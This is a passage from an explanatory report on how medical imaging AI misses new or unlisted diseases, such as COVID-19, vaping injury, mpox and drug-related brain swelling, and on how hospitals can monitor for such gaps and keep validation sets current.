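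Jang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Deep-learning algorithms for the interpretation of chest radiographs*, tested the same software on 279 infected patients in the Korean city of Daegu. It detected pneumonia in 174 of the 182 patients judged to have it, a sensitivity of 95.6%. This figure overstates the software's sensitivity because about half of the 182 had no CT scan. For them, three radiologists decided from the X-ray itself whether the patient had pneumonia, so a pneumonia too faint to show on the X-ray could not count as a miss.

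The paper's table gives a sensitivity of 93.5% for the 92 patients whose pneumonia showed on CT. (The running text gives 74.9%, apparently the AUC of 0.749 copied by mistake.) The 93.5% figure is higher than the 80.6% that Hwang and colleagues found, perhaps because the Daegu patients were more seriously ill. The two studies drew on some of the same hospitals in overlapping weeks, so they may share patients and shouldn't count as independent confirmations.

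The remaining 97 infected patients in Daegu had no pneumonia on imaging, and over half of them had no symptoms. The software gave negative results for 86 of them and for the 8 patients whose pneumonia it missed. (A flag in the wrong part of the lung also counted as negative.) That makes 94 negative results among the 279 infected patients, or about a third. Only 8 of these were false normals if the disease in question is pneumonia, but all 94 were if it is infection with the virus, even though 86 of those patients had no pneumonia on imaging.

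Ordinary pneumonia provides a rough comparison. *Clinical Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm for Detection of Pneumonia* tested a commercial algorithm on emergency patients with fever and breathing symptoms in 2018 and 2019. The algorithm detected 58.3% of all pneumonias and 81.7% of those visible on the film, with far fewer false alarms than in the study by Hwang and colleagues. The patients and reference standards differ too much for an exact comparison, but there is no sign that COVID-19 pneumonia was much harder for older software to detect than ordinary pneumonia.

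Some models flagged COVID-19 as another disease. The trade outlet HealthExec reports that radiologists at Johns Hopkins gave 88 COVID-19 films to a tuberculosis classifier, which called 78 of them positive. This result is hard to judge without knowing what share of uninfected patients the classifier would also have called positive. The same problem weakens Nabulsi and colleagues' result for Google's model, which detected most COVID-19 patients only by flagging more than 90% of all films.

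COVID-19 pneumonia looks much like other pneumonias, so these models could flag it even though the disease hadn't existed when their developers collected the images. Radiologists have trouble telling them apart too. In *Artificial Intelligence-Based Detection of Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs*, two radiologists judged which emergency films from 2020 showed COVID-19 pneumonia in particular, with a sensitivity of 50.6% and a specificity of 73%.

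Even so, a common new disease can produce many false normals without being especially hard to detect. If 20% of the patients X-rayed at the height of an outbreak had COVID-19 pneumonia, the software, with a sensitivity of 80.6%, would miss about 39 cases per 1,000 examinations. If only 1% had it, the software would miss about 2. The 95% confidence interval for the sensitivity is 71% to 90%, which gives a range of 20 to 58 missed cases when 20% of patients have the disease.

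A hospital that monitored only its model's average accuracy could have overlooked the arrival of COVID-19. Kore and colleagues tracked a classifier for 14 findings and found that its average AUC stayed steady through the first wave. The reference labels covered only those findings, so missing a COVID-19 X-ray could lower the average only if the radiologist's report mentioned one of them. A drift detector that compared new X-rays and model scores with older ones picked up the change, though with a delay. Kore and colleagues also warn that a model with only two answers might label a new disease normal, but they didn't measure this.

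Outside imaging, COVID-19 also had the opposite effect on a model, leading to too many alerts rather than false normals. Many American hospitals use software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from patients' records. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) describes how the University of Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020 for this reason. Staff can notice an excess of alerts more easily than a rise in false normals, which gives them less to look at.

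Both Korean studies ran stored films through the software afterwards, so they can't show whether a false normal harmed anyone. A patient with a film the software called normal could plausibly have gone to an open ward and infected others while waiting for a virus test, but neither study measured how often this happened.

### A new exposure: vaping

In the summer of 2019, American hospitals began admitting young people with severe lung injuries after vaping. Most had used cannabis liquids, and investigators traced many cases to the additive vitamin E acetate. The scans typically showed hazy patches in both lungs, which could easily be mistaken for an infection. Doctors made the diagnosis by asking about vaping and ruling out other causes.

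An X-ray model trained before 2019 had a fair chance of flagging these patients, for the same reason it could flag COVID-19. It would have labeled the injury consolidation or pneumonia, and a doctor who accepted that might have prescribed antibiotics and never asked about vaping. Adding a label for the disease would have helped little, because doctors need the patient's history to distinguish it from an infection. Within months, the same hospitals were filling with COVID-19 patients whose lungs looked similar.

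The outbreak also faded quickly, with far fewer cases by early 2020. A developer who needed a year to collect films, label them and retrain the model would have released the new version after most patients had been discharged.

### A known disease in new patients: mpox

Mpox is a viral disease that causes a rash. Doctors first recognised it in people in 1970, and for decades most known cases were in central and west Africa. In 2022 it spread to more than a hundred countries, mainly among men who have sex with men. For a skin clinic in Europe, the frequency in the formula rose from practically zero to a level worth planning for, even though the disease was not new.

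The appearance of mpox also changed. Textbook pictures show a rash of many blisters over the face and limbs, but many patients in 2022 had only a few sores, often on the genitals or around the anus, and some had just one. A model trained on the textbook pictures might have missed these patients even though mpox was in its label set, which makes the 2022 form a hidden subclass.

The World Health Organization replaced "monkeypox" with "mpox" in November 2022, so anyone who searches old records has to use both words. Prompts to an image-text model also need both, because the model may have been trained only on the older name.

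A skin model without mpox in its label set would probably have diagnosed it as another disease, such as herpes or syphilis, because many skin models have no "normal" answer. Clinicians might then have missed the chance to warn the patient's contacts. A false normal is more likely from a model that checks only for skin cancer and reports everything else as "no suspicious lesion".

Sometimes only a disease's frequency changes. Measles looks as it always has, but in 2025 the United States had more cases than in any year since the early 1990s. A developer who left measles out of a model for diagnosing rashes because American clinics rarely saw it would now have to reconsider.

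### A complication of a new treatment

Lecanemab and donanemab are antibodies that clear amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease. American regulators approved them in 2023 and 2024. In some patients they cause brain swelling or small bleeds, which radiologists call amyloid-related imaging abnormalities, or ARIA. Most of these patients feel nothing, but a few become seriously ill or die. Doctors therefore order MRI scans on a schedule during treatment and may pause the drug if they find ARIA.

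Small bleeds are common in old people's brains, so a model that detects them was probably trained on similar ones, although the antibody drugs make them more frequent and change their clinical meaning. The swelling is more likely to be missing from the training data. Before these drugs, it was unusual and seen mostly in a rare inflammation of the brain's blood vessels, and mild cases are faint on scans. A model built to find strokes and tumours could well give such a scan low scores for every finding it checks.

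The treated patients are also concentrated in certain hospitals. If 100 of every 1,000 people scanned at a memory clinic are on these drugs, 15 of them develop swelling, and the software flags five of those, the clinic gets 10 false normals per 1,000 scans. The rate across a whole country would be tiny. The film of the man with the broken rib might have turned out normal, but doctors ordered these patients' scans specifically to look for the complication the model doesn't cover.

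### A new definition

A revised disease classification can immediately make a model wrong, even though the patients and images are the same. The kind of error depends on what the revision changes.

When a new definition widens a disease, some people who were previously considered healthy now have it. In 2017, American heart specialists lowered the threshold for high blood pressure from 140/90 to 130/80. A model trained on the old definition would label a reading of 135/85 normal, which was correct when the developers chose the labels but became a false normal when the guideline changed. In the formula, the frequency of the disease rises, and all the added patients are people the model was trained to label normal.

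When the definition of a disease narrows, a deployed model can report the disease in patients who no longer meet the definition. In 2016, an international group of pathologists decided that one slow-growing thyroid tumour, until then classified as a form of papillary carcinoma, should no longer count as cancer. Software that kept the old label would still report these tumours as cancer, and some patients might have more surgery than they need.

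Splitting a disease is harder to deal with. Since 2021, the World Health Organization's classification of brain tumours has reserved the name "glioblastoma" in adults for tumours without a mutation in the IDH genes. Tumours with the mutation that used to share the name, which tend to grow more slowly, are now classed as astrocytomas. A model trained earlier would still flag both as tumours, so the change creates no false normals, but its "glioblastoma" label now covers two diseases with different outlooks. Relabelling the old cases requires a genetic test result, which many older records don't include.

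If only a disease's name changes, the problem is mostly clerical, as long as someone updates the software's output and the search terms used to find new training cases.

### Why the first cases make poor training data

The natural response to a new disease is to collect cases and train a model on them. Hundreds of teams did this in 2020. Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, searched for papers from January to early October of that year on COVID-19 models for chest X-rays and CT scans. They examined 319 in full and kept the 61 whose methods met a minimum standard of documentation. They judged none of the 61 models fit for clinical use. The 2021 journal version includes 62 papers and reaches the same conclusion.

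Sixteen of the 61 papers took their ordinary pneumonia cases from a collection of X-rays of children aged one to five, while the COVID-19 patients were adults. A network can separate those two groups by ribcage size without learning anything about the virus. Roberts and colleagues also describe an experiment in which researchers removed the lungs from the images. A program could still identify which public collection an image came from, with AUCs between 0.92 and 1.00, and it distinguished COVID-19 cases from others with an AUC of 0.68.

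Collecting all the films in one city doesn't remove the problem. In Jang and colleagues' data from Daegu, 89% of the infected patients with pneumonia had their X-ray taken at the bedside, compared with 29% of those without pneumonia. A rule that ignored the lungs and called every bedside film pneumonia would have had a sensitivity of 89% and a specificity of 71%, for an AUC of 0.80. Age would also have helped predict pneumonia, since the median was 73.5 years in patients who had it and 32 in those who didn't. A network that learns such a shortcut will tend to miss pneumonia in young patients who are well enough to stand for the X-ray.

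Images of early cases can also be mislabelled or unrepresentative. Anyone could upload images to many of the public collections, with no guarantee that the patient had a confirmed infection. Doctors are more likely to publish severe or unusual cases than mild ones. An early virus test can also miss an infection, and the patient's film may then be used in training as "no COVID-19".

Testing was often as flawed as training. Of the 61 papers, 47 used only test images from the same source as the training images. Thirteen claimed to use outside data, but in one of these the researchers had unknowingly tested on a collection that contained their own training images. Public collections contained images copied from one another, creating what Roberts and colleagues call "Frankenstein datasets".

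The review assessed methods, and it excluded some papers from leading journals for poor documentation, so it can't show that every early model would have failed. Other teams tested some of these models. *The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions* (2021) tested three published networks with AUCs above 0.93 on a public test set. The networks could not distinguish the classes on films from a hospital trust. Maps of the image regions they responded to often highlighted bones and soft tissue, even when the answer was right. *Deep learning-based COVID-19 pneumonia classification using chest CT images* (2021) reports similar results for CT, with performance close to random guessing on collections from elsewhere.

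*A Prospective Observational Study to Investigate Performance of a Chest X-ray* (2021) followed a COVID-19 model in live use at 12 American hospitals, where it had an AUC of 0.70. Even in its best period, early 2021, it flagged only 55% of the infected patients. Its AUC was about the same as the 0.71 that Hwang and colleagues measured for software with no specific training on the disease. The patients differed, so the comparison is weak, but it gives no reason to think that hurried training helped much. However, Hwang and colleagues list specially trained models with AUCs of 0.81 to 0.99, each on its own test set, and expect that training on COVID-19 films might have improved the product they tested.

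Testing on outside data can also fail to expose a shortcut. If hospitals everywhere X-ray their sickest patients in bed, a network that relies on signs of the bedside machine will do well everywhere. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* warns of this kind of problem and recommends collecting and processing training X-rays in the same way as those the model will be used on.

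Roberts and colleagues also suggest that developers run the new model on films from before the disease existed, which takes little effort. Nobody had COVID-19 in 2018, so any COVID-19 diagnosis the model makes on a film from that year is wrong, and no panel of experts is needed to confirm it. This check reveals only false alarms. Measuring how many patients the model misses still requires confirmed cases, including mild ones, from hospitals that supplied none of the training films.

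## Noticing missed diseases while the system is in use

A hospital can collect confirmed cases of a new disease only after somebody has noticed it. If the model reports most patients who have the disease as normal, the hospital can't use the model's results to tell them from healthy people and has to find them some other way.

### Why the share of normal results is a poor alarm

The easiest method is to count normal results, because the software already stores every result. A rise in their number might reveal a disease that the model misses.

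Suppose a hospital takes 500 chest films a day and the model labels 60% of them, or 300, as normal. A new disease then appears in 0.5% of patients, or 2.5 a day, and the model labels 70% of their films as normal, which adds 1.75 false normals a day. These patients take the place of 2.5 ordinary patients, 1.5 of whom the model would have labeled normal. The expected number of films labeled normal therefore rises by only 0.25 a day, from 300 to 300.25.

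Chance alone moves the count much more than that. Its standard deviation is √(500 × 0.6 × 0.4), or about 11 films a day. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the hospital would have to average its counts over about 32 years, and nothing else that affects the count could change in that time.

The count also doesn't reliably track the number of false normals. If the model called 60% of the new patients normal, the count would stay at 300 despite 1.5 false normals a day, and at 50% it would fall. Only a very common disease would show up quickly. If 20% of patients had it, the count would rise by 10 a day and about a week of data would be enough to detect it, but 70 patients a day would get false normals in the meantime.

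The table lists six other methods.

| Method | What it can detect | Delay | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift statistics | A change in many images or scores at once | Days to months | Low, plus the time to investigate alarms | Rare diseases |
| Comparison with the radiologist's report | Films the model called normal and the radiologist didn't | About a day | Someone has to sort many trivial disagreements | Whatever the radiologist also missed |
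| Linkage to later diagnoses | Patients called normal who turned out to be ill | Days to many months | Access to patients' records | Patients who never get the diagnosis, or get it elsewhere |
| Review of a random sample of normals | Anything the reviewer can recognise | 26 days in the example | 20 extra readings a day | Diseases too faint or unfamiliar for the reviewer |
| Reports from users | Cases that surprised a doctor | Unpredictable | Low | Most cases |
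| Public-health alerts | Diseases that someone elsewhere has recognised | Days to months after the first patients | Very low | Gaps that involve no outbreak |

### Drift statistics

A drift detector compares a batch of recent films with an older batch, without needing their diagnoses, and estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference that large. *CheXstray* (Soin, 2022) tested an early version on public chest X-rays with artificially introduced changes.

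Kore and colleagues had a real change to work with, the arrival of COVID-19. Their 239,235 films came from 78,542 adults at a three-site hospital group in Mississauga, Ontario, between January 2016 and December 2020. Their most sensitive detector worked as follows:

1. Draw 500 films from one 30-day period and 500 from a later one, with 30 days between the two.
2. Reduce each film to 512 features with an autoencoder, and add the classifier's 14 scores.
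3. Measure the difference between the batches with a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy, which is close to zero when both come from the same mix of films.
4. Shuffle all the films into two random batches many times, and count how often these differ by at least as much as the real ones.

A share below 5% counted as drift. The detector was late to detect both the start and the end of the first wave. Some delay is built in because the recent batch covers a month, and the team had to lengthen that period when fewer patients came. Kore and colleagues describe the change as obvious to radiologists at the hospitals.

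The team also simulated changes by adding patients of one kind to batches of 4,000 films. An extra 5% of patients aged 18 to 35 set off the alarm, but patients over 65 set it off only at an extra 30%, and the team could not explain the difference. Male patients set it off at an extra 40% in batches of 4,000 films, but no increase did so in batches of 500. A hospital that takes 500 films a day collects 4,000 in eight days, whereas one that takes 50,000 a year needs a month.

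The disease in the example would account for 20 of those 4,000 films, a tenth of the smallest change the team tried. But a disease may alter a film more than the patient's age does. *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (2024) found that monitoring departments separately can help. If all the new patients come through an emergency department that takes 100 films a day, their films make up 2.5% of that department's total, compared with 0.5% across all departments.

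A newer system tracks each finding with a running total, called a CUSUM chart. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tested it on two commercial products, using stored films from two hospital groups in Britain's National Health Service (NHS). The chart compares each result with the one expected for a patient of that age and sex. Suppose the software normally flags consolidation in 10% of such patients, and the chart is set to detect a doubling of the odds, which would raise the share to 18%. Each film flagged for consolidation then adds 0.60 to the total, and each unflagged film subtracts 0.10. The total normally drifts down, but it climbs towards an alarm limit if flags become more common.

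Small changes build up on such a chart instead of disappearing in the daily variation. Even so, the disease in the example would have little effect on it. If the software labelled every flagged patient's disease as consolidation, the share would rise from 10% to 10.1%.

In 898 films from one of the hospital groups, the charts flagged changes in a few findings, such as fewer calcified aortas than expected. Luis and colleagues ran many charts, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, and accept that some of the signals may be due to chance. A separate check for unusual images picked out 78 films, 90% of which had a real problem such as poor positioning or an implant. But the team set the cut-off near the 90th percentile of the same films, so the check would have picked out nearly a tenth of them whatever they showed. Some of the team work for Newton's Tree, which makes the monitoring platform.

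Even a true alarm doesn't show that the model is misdiagnosing anyone. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) changed the features inside two chest X-ray classifiers only in ways that the last step of the calculation ignores, so every score stayed the same. A monitor that tracked the features raised an alarm in all six tests, while one that tracked the scores raised none. When the team distorted the images with blur, noise and similar effects, the feature monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the score monitor in 52%.

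Badea and colleagues treat an alarm without any change in the scores as harmless. That was true in their experiment, because the patients' diseases hadn't changed. With a disease outside the label set, the same pattern could mean that the features have changed but the scores are still normal. A hospital looking for new diseases therefore has a reason to monitor features as well as scores, and to accept more false alarms. How well this works for diseases is unknown, because none of the 30 distortions tested was a disease.

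### Comparing the model with the radiologist's report

In a hospital where radiologists report every film, a program can list the films that the model labelled normal and the radiologist didn't. The 1.75 patients a day would appear on that list within about a day, provided that the radiologists described what they saw. This would work even before the disease had a name, because several reports of "hazy patches at the edges of both lungs" on films labelled normal would be enough to prompt someone to investigate.

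Missed diseases are hard to find in a list of disagreements between the software and radiologists because the list contains many other films. In *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists' workload*, three radiologists re-read 1,670 films from two Dutch hospitals. At the manufacturer's threshold, the software called 753 of them normal, but the radiologists found something on 311 of these (41%). In 202 of the 311, the findings were clinically irrelevant, such as a medical device or a calcified aorta. At that rate, a hospital where the software called 300 films normal each day would have 124 disagreements a day to sort. The real number would probably be lower because routine reports leave out many trivial findings.

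The same comparison can reveal the radiologist's mistakes. *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* reports 5,289 disagreements among 25,104 films. An outside radiologist picked out 47 that seemed to matter, and the hospitals' own radiologists confirmed 35, or one in 151 disagreements. Nobody re-read the films on which the software and the report agreed, so any disease that both missed went undetected.

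A report is an independent check only if the radiologist wrote it before seeing the model's result. In *Multi-Site Real-World Performance of Commercial AI for Pulmonary and Incidental Pulmonary Embolism* (2026), a study of software for detecting blood clots in the lungs, radiologists could see the result for every scan they reported. A silent trial avoids this problem by running the software on current patients without showing its output to anyone treating them. *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026) used this design at several centres. A silent trial ends when normal use begins, but a hospital could still hide the result for a few randomly chosen films each day until the radiologist has signed the report.

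### Readers who trust a negative result

That precaution is worth the trouble only if a negative result changes how people read. *MDEF-AI* proposes the term "AI omission trust" for treating the absence of an alert as evidence that the patient is safe. It offers a theory of this effect but does not measure it, and most of the experimental evidence concerns wrong advice in general.

The clearest experiment, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, is by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. Each suggestion was a category on a standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced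 readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The effect is large, but there was no real product, and the readers had just seen 10 correct suggestions in a row.

*Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 11 radiologists read 18,680 chest films over four months. With AI they were 1.5 seconds faster per film, and they saved time only on films where the software found nothing. They may have looked at these films less carefully, or they may only have finished a normal report sooner. Either way, they spent less time on the films where an unlisted disease would be.

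Trust may also grow with use. Luis and colleagues asked four readers at each of two hospital groups to accept or reject the software's results in ten sessions over three months. The fitted rate of agreement rose from about 70% to about 83% among the trainee radiologists at one group, who did the work around their clinical duties. It didn't rise among the experienced radiographers at the other, who had time set aside. Nobody had established the true diagnoses, so the rise could reflect justified trust. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found over-reliance or a related bias in ten and also describes clinicians who trusted AI too little.

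In the Korean COVID-19 study, most of the doctors who had suspected pneumonia in the patient with a blood clot changed their minds because of the software's low score. They were right to stop suspecting pneumonia, but the patient was still seriously ill.

### Waiting for the later diagnosis

A hospital can also search medical records for diseases diagnosed later in patients whom the model classified as normal. This works even if the radiologist missed the disease too, but it can be slow. UCLH (2026), a London hospital trust, reports on a trial in which 558 patients turned out to have lung cancer. The median time to diagnosis was 38 days when the software and the radiologist had both judged the X-ray abnormal, and 177 days when both had judged it normal. The wait would be much shorter for an acute infection.

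When a patient is diagnosed with a disease the model didn't report, someone has to look at the earlier X-ray again to check whether the disease was visible on it. According to UCLH, X-rays detect only four out of five lung cancers.

A new disease also has no diagnosis code to search for. The American code for vaping-related illness took effect in April 2020, when the outbreak was largely over. The hospital can instead count patients who are admitted for any reason within two weeks of a normal result. If 2% of patients with normal results, or six a day, are usually admitted, and half of those whose new disease the model missed are admitted, the count rises by about 0.85 a day against a daily variation of 2.4. Detecting that rise would take about seven weeks of data plus two weeks of waiting, compared with 32 years using the count of normal results. Counting admissions is faster because they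 are rare among healthy people and common among patients the model missed.

Records can also make a model look much better than it is, because doctors order more tests for patients the model has flagged. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and the model flags 60 of them along with 90 healthy patients. All 150 then have a CT scan. A tenth of the 850 unflagged patients have a CT scan for some other reason, and these scans find the disease in 4 of the 40 patients the model missed. The records show 64 patients with the disease, 60 of them flagged, so the model's sensitivity appears to be 94% when it is actually 60%.

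This distortion is called verification bias. If the scanned tenth were chosen at random, each of the four cases would represent ten, and counting 40 missed patients would bring the figure back to 60%. But doctors choose whom to scan by symptoms, so this correction doesn't work.

Verification bias has affected research on software that reports normal films without a radiologist. Oxipit cites a Finnish study that tested its product on 9,579 films from primary care and found a sensitivity of 99.8% and a specificity of 36.4%. *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists’ workload* points out that experts reviewed only the films on which the software and the original report disagreed. A film that both had wrongly called normal would count as a correct answer, so the 99.8% is probably too high.

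### Reviewing a random sample of normals

The most direct method is for a radiologist to re-read some of the films the model called normal, chosen at random. If a share *q* of those films belongs to patients with the new disease, the chance that a sample of *n* includes at least one of them is:

chance of at least one missed case = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

In the example, q is 1.75 ÷ 300.25, or 0.58%, and the chance reaches 95% at 513 films. Reviewing that many takes 26 days at 20 films a day, and in that time the model reports about 45 patients with the disease as normal. To finish within a week, the hospital would have to review 74 films a day.

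The calculation assumes that the reviewer recognises the disease on every film and that one case is enough to raise suspicion. The table shows the effect of relaxing each assumption separately, and of a rarer disease.

| Situation | Films to review | Days at 20 a day |
|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 513 | 26 |
| The reviewer recognises only half the cases | 1,027 | 52 |
| It takes three cases before anyone sees a pattern | About 1,080 | 54 |
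| The disease occurs in 0.1% of patients | 2,567 | 129 |

The third row may be the most realistic, because reviewers can mistake a single odd film for an ordinary miss. If 4% of the films the model calls normal have some other abnormality, the 513 sampled films will include about 20 ordinary misses. Reviewers therefore need to record what each miss looked like, and someone has to compare the notes.

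Reviewers may trust the model too much if they know it called every film in the pile normal. To reduce this risk, the hospital can mix in some flagged films and hide the model's results. It can also add films from patients who came back ill, which are more likely to show a missed disease, but it has to count these separately because they would distort the estimated miss rate.

*Accuracy of an artificial intelligence-enabled diagnostic assistance device* (Kumar, Patel and colleagues, 2024) describes a one-off audit of 522 films, randomly sampled from an NHS trust. Two radiologists agreed on the correct answer for each film. Some of the team worked for Qure.ai, whose software they were testing. The sample was about as large as the one in the example, but it came from all films, not just those the software reported as normal. It also covered only three months, so detecting a disease that arrived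 later would have required another audit.

Manufacturers may concentrate the checking at the start. Oxipit's *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?* describes three stages: a test on old films, a period in which staff monitor the software's reports, and reporting without supervision. Monitoring in the second stage can't reveal a disease that first appears during the third.

Audits often report the negative predictive value, which is the share of normal results that are correct. This figure barely changes when a rare disease appears, and in the example it would fall by about 0.6 percentage points. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* cites an emergency department where 4 of 346 patients had a pneumothorax. The software found three of them, and its negative predictive value was 99.7%. A program that called every film normal would have scored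 98.8%.

### What radiologists found among the AI's normals

Several teams have had radiologists examine every film that software would clear without human review.

| Where | Films called normal | Abnormal on review | Most serious misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two NHS trusts, in live use | 930 | 36 (4%) | None judged clinically significant |
| Four Danish hospitals, stored films | 130 | 10 (8%) | 1 critical |
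| Two Dutch hospitals, cautious threshold | 314 | 60 (19%) | 4 urgent |
| Two Dutch hospitals, manufacturer's threshold | 753 | 311 (41%) | 28 urgent |

The percentages aren't comparable, because each team had its own definition of "abnormal" and its own mix of patients.

The first row comes from *Real-World Performance of Autonomously Reporting Normal Chest Radiographs in NHS Trusts* (Smith, Naunton Morgan and colleagues, 2023). General practitioners requested 4,654 X-rays over six weeks, and the software issued reports on those it scored as least abnormal. A radiologist then checked each of these X-rays, on average within four hours, so no patient depended on the software alone for long. For the analysis, the team reset the threshold so that the software would report 20% of the X-rays at each trust as normal.

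Ten of the 36 misses were long-standing bone abnormalities, including old rib fractures. Nine were films too poor in quality to call normal, and four showed things outside the existing categories, such as a displaced windpipe. Checking every cleared film produces this kind of record, which could reveal a new disease.

The result is reassuring, but less so than "none clinically significant" suggests. Finding no significant misses in 930 films is compatible with a miss rate of about one in 310. The seven findings listed as significant include neither consolidation nor fractures, so hazy patches from a new lung infection would not be on the list. One radiologist did 84% of the checking and apparently knew that the software had called every film normal. All five members of the team worked for behold.ai, which makes the software.

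The Dutch results include a probable coverage gap. One of the four urgent misses at the cautious threshold was a mass at the root of the lung, which a CT scan confirmed. A widened mediastinum is one of the software's ten findings, but the software checks for widening only in the upper part, and the researchers suspect this is why it missed the mass.

Radiologists also miss many abnormalities. The Danish study, *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner, Müller and colleagues, 2023), compared the software with the original radiology reports for 1,529 patients. The software flagged 99.1% of the abnormal films, while the reports mentioned an abnormality on 72.3%. For critical findings, the figures were 99.8% and 93.5%. The software missed so few because it flagged films very readily, clearing only 120 of the 429 normal ones.

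A follow-up study in 2024 made a fairer comparison by setting the software to miss the same share of abnormal films as radiologists' reports did, 12.8%. According to Physician's Weekly, the software then missed a critical finding on 2.2% of the abnormal films and the reports on 1.1%. Plesner told HCPLive that this is probably because radiologists take the patient's clinical situation into account, and concluded that software issuing normal reports has to be more sensitive than a radiologist. The same number of misses can therefore do different amounts of harm, which is a good reason to grade each miss by severity in an audit.

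Reviewers of this research disagree about whether it supports using current systems to rule out disease without a radiologist. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* concludes that these systems can safely clear over 40% of normal films on average, with a mean sensitivity of up to 97.8%, but notes a lack of studies in real conditions. *Benchmarking Classification Tasks of Chest X-ray AI* (2025), which tested models on public and private collections from several countries, finds no support for using current systems as interchangeable stand-alone tools for ruling out disease. The second position fits the evidence better, because a sensitivity of 97.8% still means 22 misses per 1,000 abnormal films, and none of these studies tested a disease that appeared after the software was built.

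*Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage* describes an arrangement that a clinic in Singapore has tried since January 2025. Its doctors can act at once on any film that the software labels normal, and a radiologist still reports the film by the next day. This limits the delay in correcting a wrong result to about a day, but it saves no radiologists' time.

### Reports from users

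Doctors who discover a false normal can report it to the hospital or the manufacturer. Collecting these reports costs little, and they may include details that statistics would leave out, such as the patient's job or a new drug. But Nash and colleagues consider them insufficient for software that works alone, because users report few of the problems they have with medical devices.

In the example, the model misses about 52 patients a month. If doctors discover one in ten of these errors and report one in twenty of those they discover, the hospital receives a report only about once every four months. It can raise both shares by telling doctors which diseases the model doesn't cover and by putting a "report this result" button next to the image. Each report should include the film, the scores, the threshold and the software version, so that someone can tell whether the disease was missing from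 the label set or the model failed on a disease it covers.

*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment* cites a national survey in which 58.1% of American hospitals monitored their AI after introducing it in 2024, most of them without continuous drift detection. The Mayo Clinic is better equipped, and *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how it monitors 17 radiology algorithms. Luis and colleagues summarise this monitoring as daily, weekly and yearly checks of use, failures, drift and user feedback.

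Smaller hospitals can join a shared programme. *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* lists several run by the American College of Radiology, including Assess-AI, which monitors how algorithms perform in practice. Pooling data could reveal a disease that each hospital has seen only once, but only if hospitals submit the individual cases that the AI wrongly reported as normal, as well as average accuracy.

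### Alerts from outside

The first useful warning of an outbreak will often come from a public-health agency. The World Health Organization published a notice about pneumonia of unknown cause in Wuhan on 5 January 2020, before most hospitals had a patient with COVID-19. The American alert to doctors about illness from vaping, however, came at the end of August 2019, when hospitals had already been admitting patients for weeks. These alerts don't cover a hidden subclass of an old disease, and hospitals have to follow drug regulators' warnings for the complications of a new treatment.

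An alert helps only if someone at the hospital is responsible for checking whether the disease is visible on the images and whether the model covers it. Once doctors can confirm the diagnosis, that person can run the model on the first patients' images. In the example, ten confirmed patients arrive in four days. If the model calls seven of them normal, the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate is 35% to 93%. This estimate is imprecise, but it shows a serious problem three weeks before the random audit would probably have found its first case.

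The hospital can then search earlier normal results for patients with matching symptoms, as long as it has kept the data. At one of the two hospital groups in the study by Luis and colleagues, the monitoring platform deleted its raw data after 30 days, before the team had extracted them, so nobody could reconstruct what the software had reported.

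## Keeping the validation set current

The first confirmed patients with a new disease are the best cases for testing the model's next version. If the developer never adds them to the validation set, the score will not show how well the model detects that disease. If the developer instead replaces the whole set whenever something changes, nobody can tell whether a higher score comes from a better model or from easier cases.

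### What an old score is worth today

A validation set reflects the patients of the years when it was collected. FDA's *Methods and Tools for Effective Postmarket Monitoring* notes that patients, imaging protocols and scanners change over time and differ between sites.

Suppose a set contains 1,000 diseased patients and the model flags 935 of them, a sensitivity of 93.5%. Then a new disease appears, and the model flags only 40% of the patients who have it. Once they make up a tenth of all diseased patients at the hospital, the current figure comes from weighting each sensitivity by its share of today's patients:

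current sensitivity = sum over all diseases of (share of diseased patients × sensitivity)

That gives an overall sensitivity of 0.9 × 93.5% + 0.1 × 40%, or 88.2%. The share of diseased patients the model misses has nearly doubled, from 6.5% to 11.8%, but sensitivity measured on the old set is still 93.5%. If the new disease made up only 1% of diseased patients, overall sensitivity would be 93.0%.

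This reweighting needs two new numbers, the new disease's share of cases and the model's sensitivity to it. The share has to come from a random sample of recent patients or from diagnosis records, because a collection of interesting cases would exaggerate it. The sensitivity has to come from confirmed patients, but a rough value is often enough. If the 40% came from a test in which the model flagged four of ten patients, its 95% confidence interval would run from 12% to 74%. The overall sensitivity would then be between 85.4% and 91.5%, ignoring the uncertainty in the other numbers. Ten patients are too few to estimate the sensitivity to the new disease precisely, but they are enough to show that 93.5% is out of date. The calculation assumes that the older diseases still look the same and occur in the same proportions.

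Reweighting the validation set to match today's patients can reverse a decision about an update. Suppose the next version detects 80% of patients with the new disease and 92.5% of those with other diseases. It scores one percentage point lower than its predecessor on the old set, so a developer who relied on that set would reject it. On today's patients, however, it detects 91.3% of cases, while its predecessor detects 88.2%.

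### Why not use new cases every time

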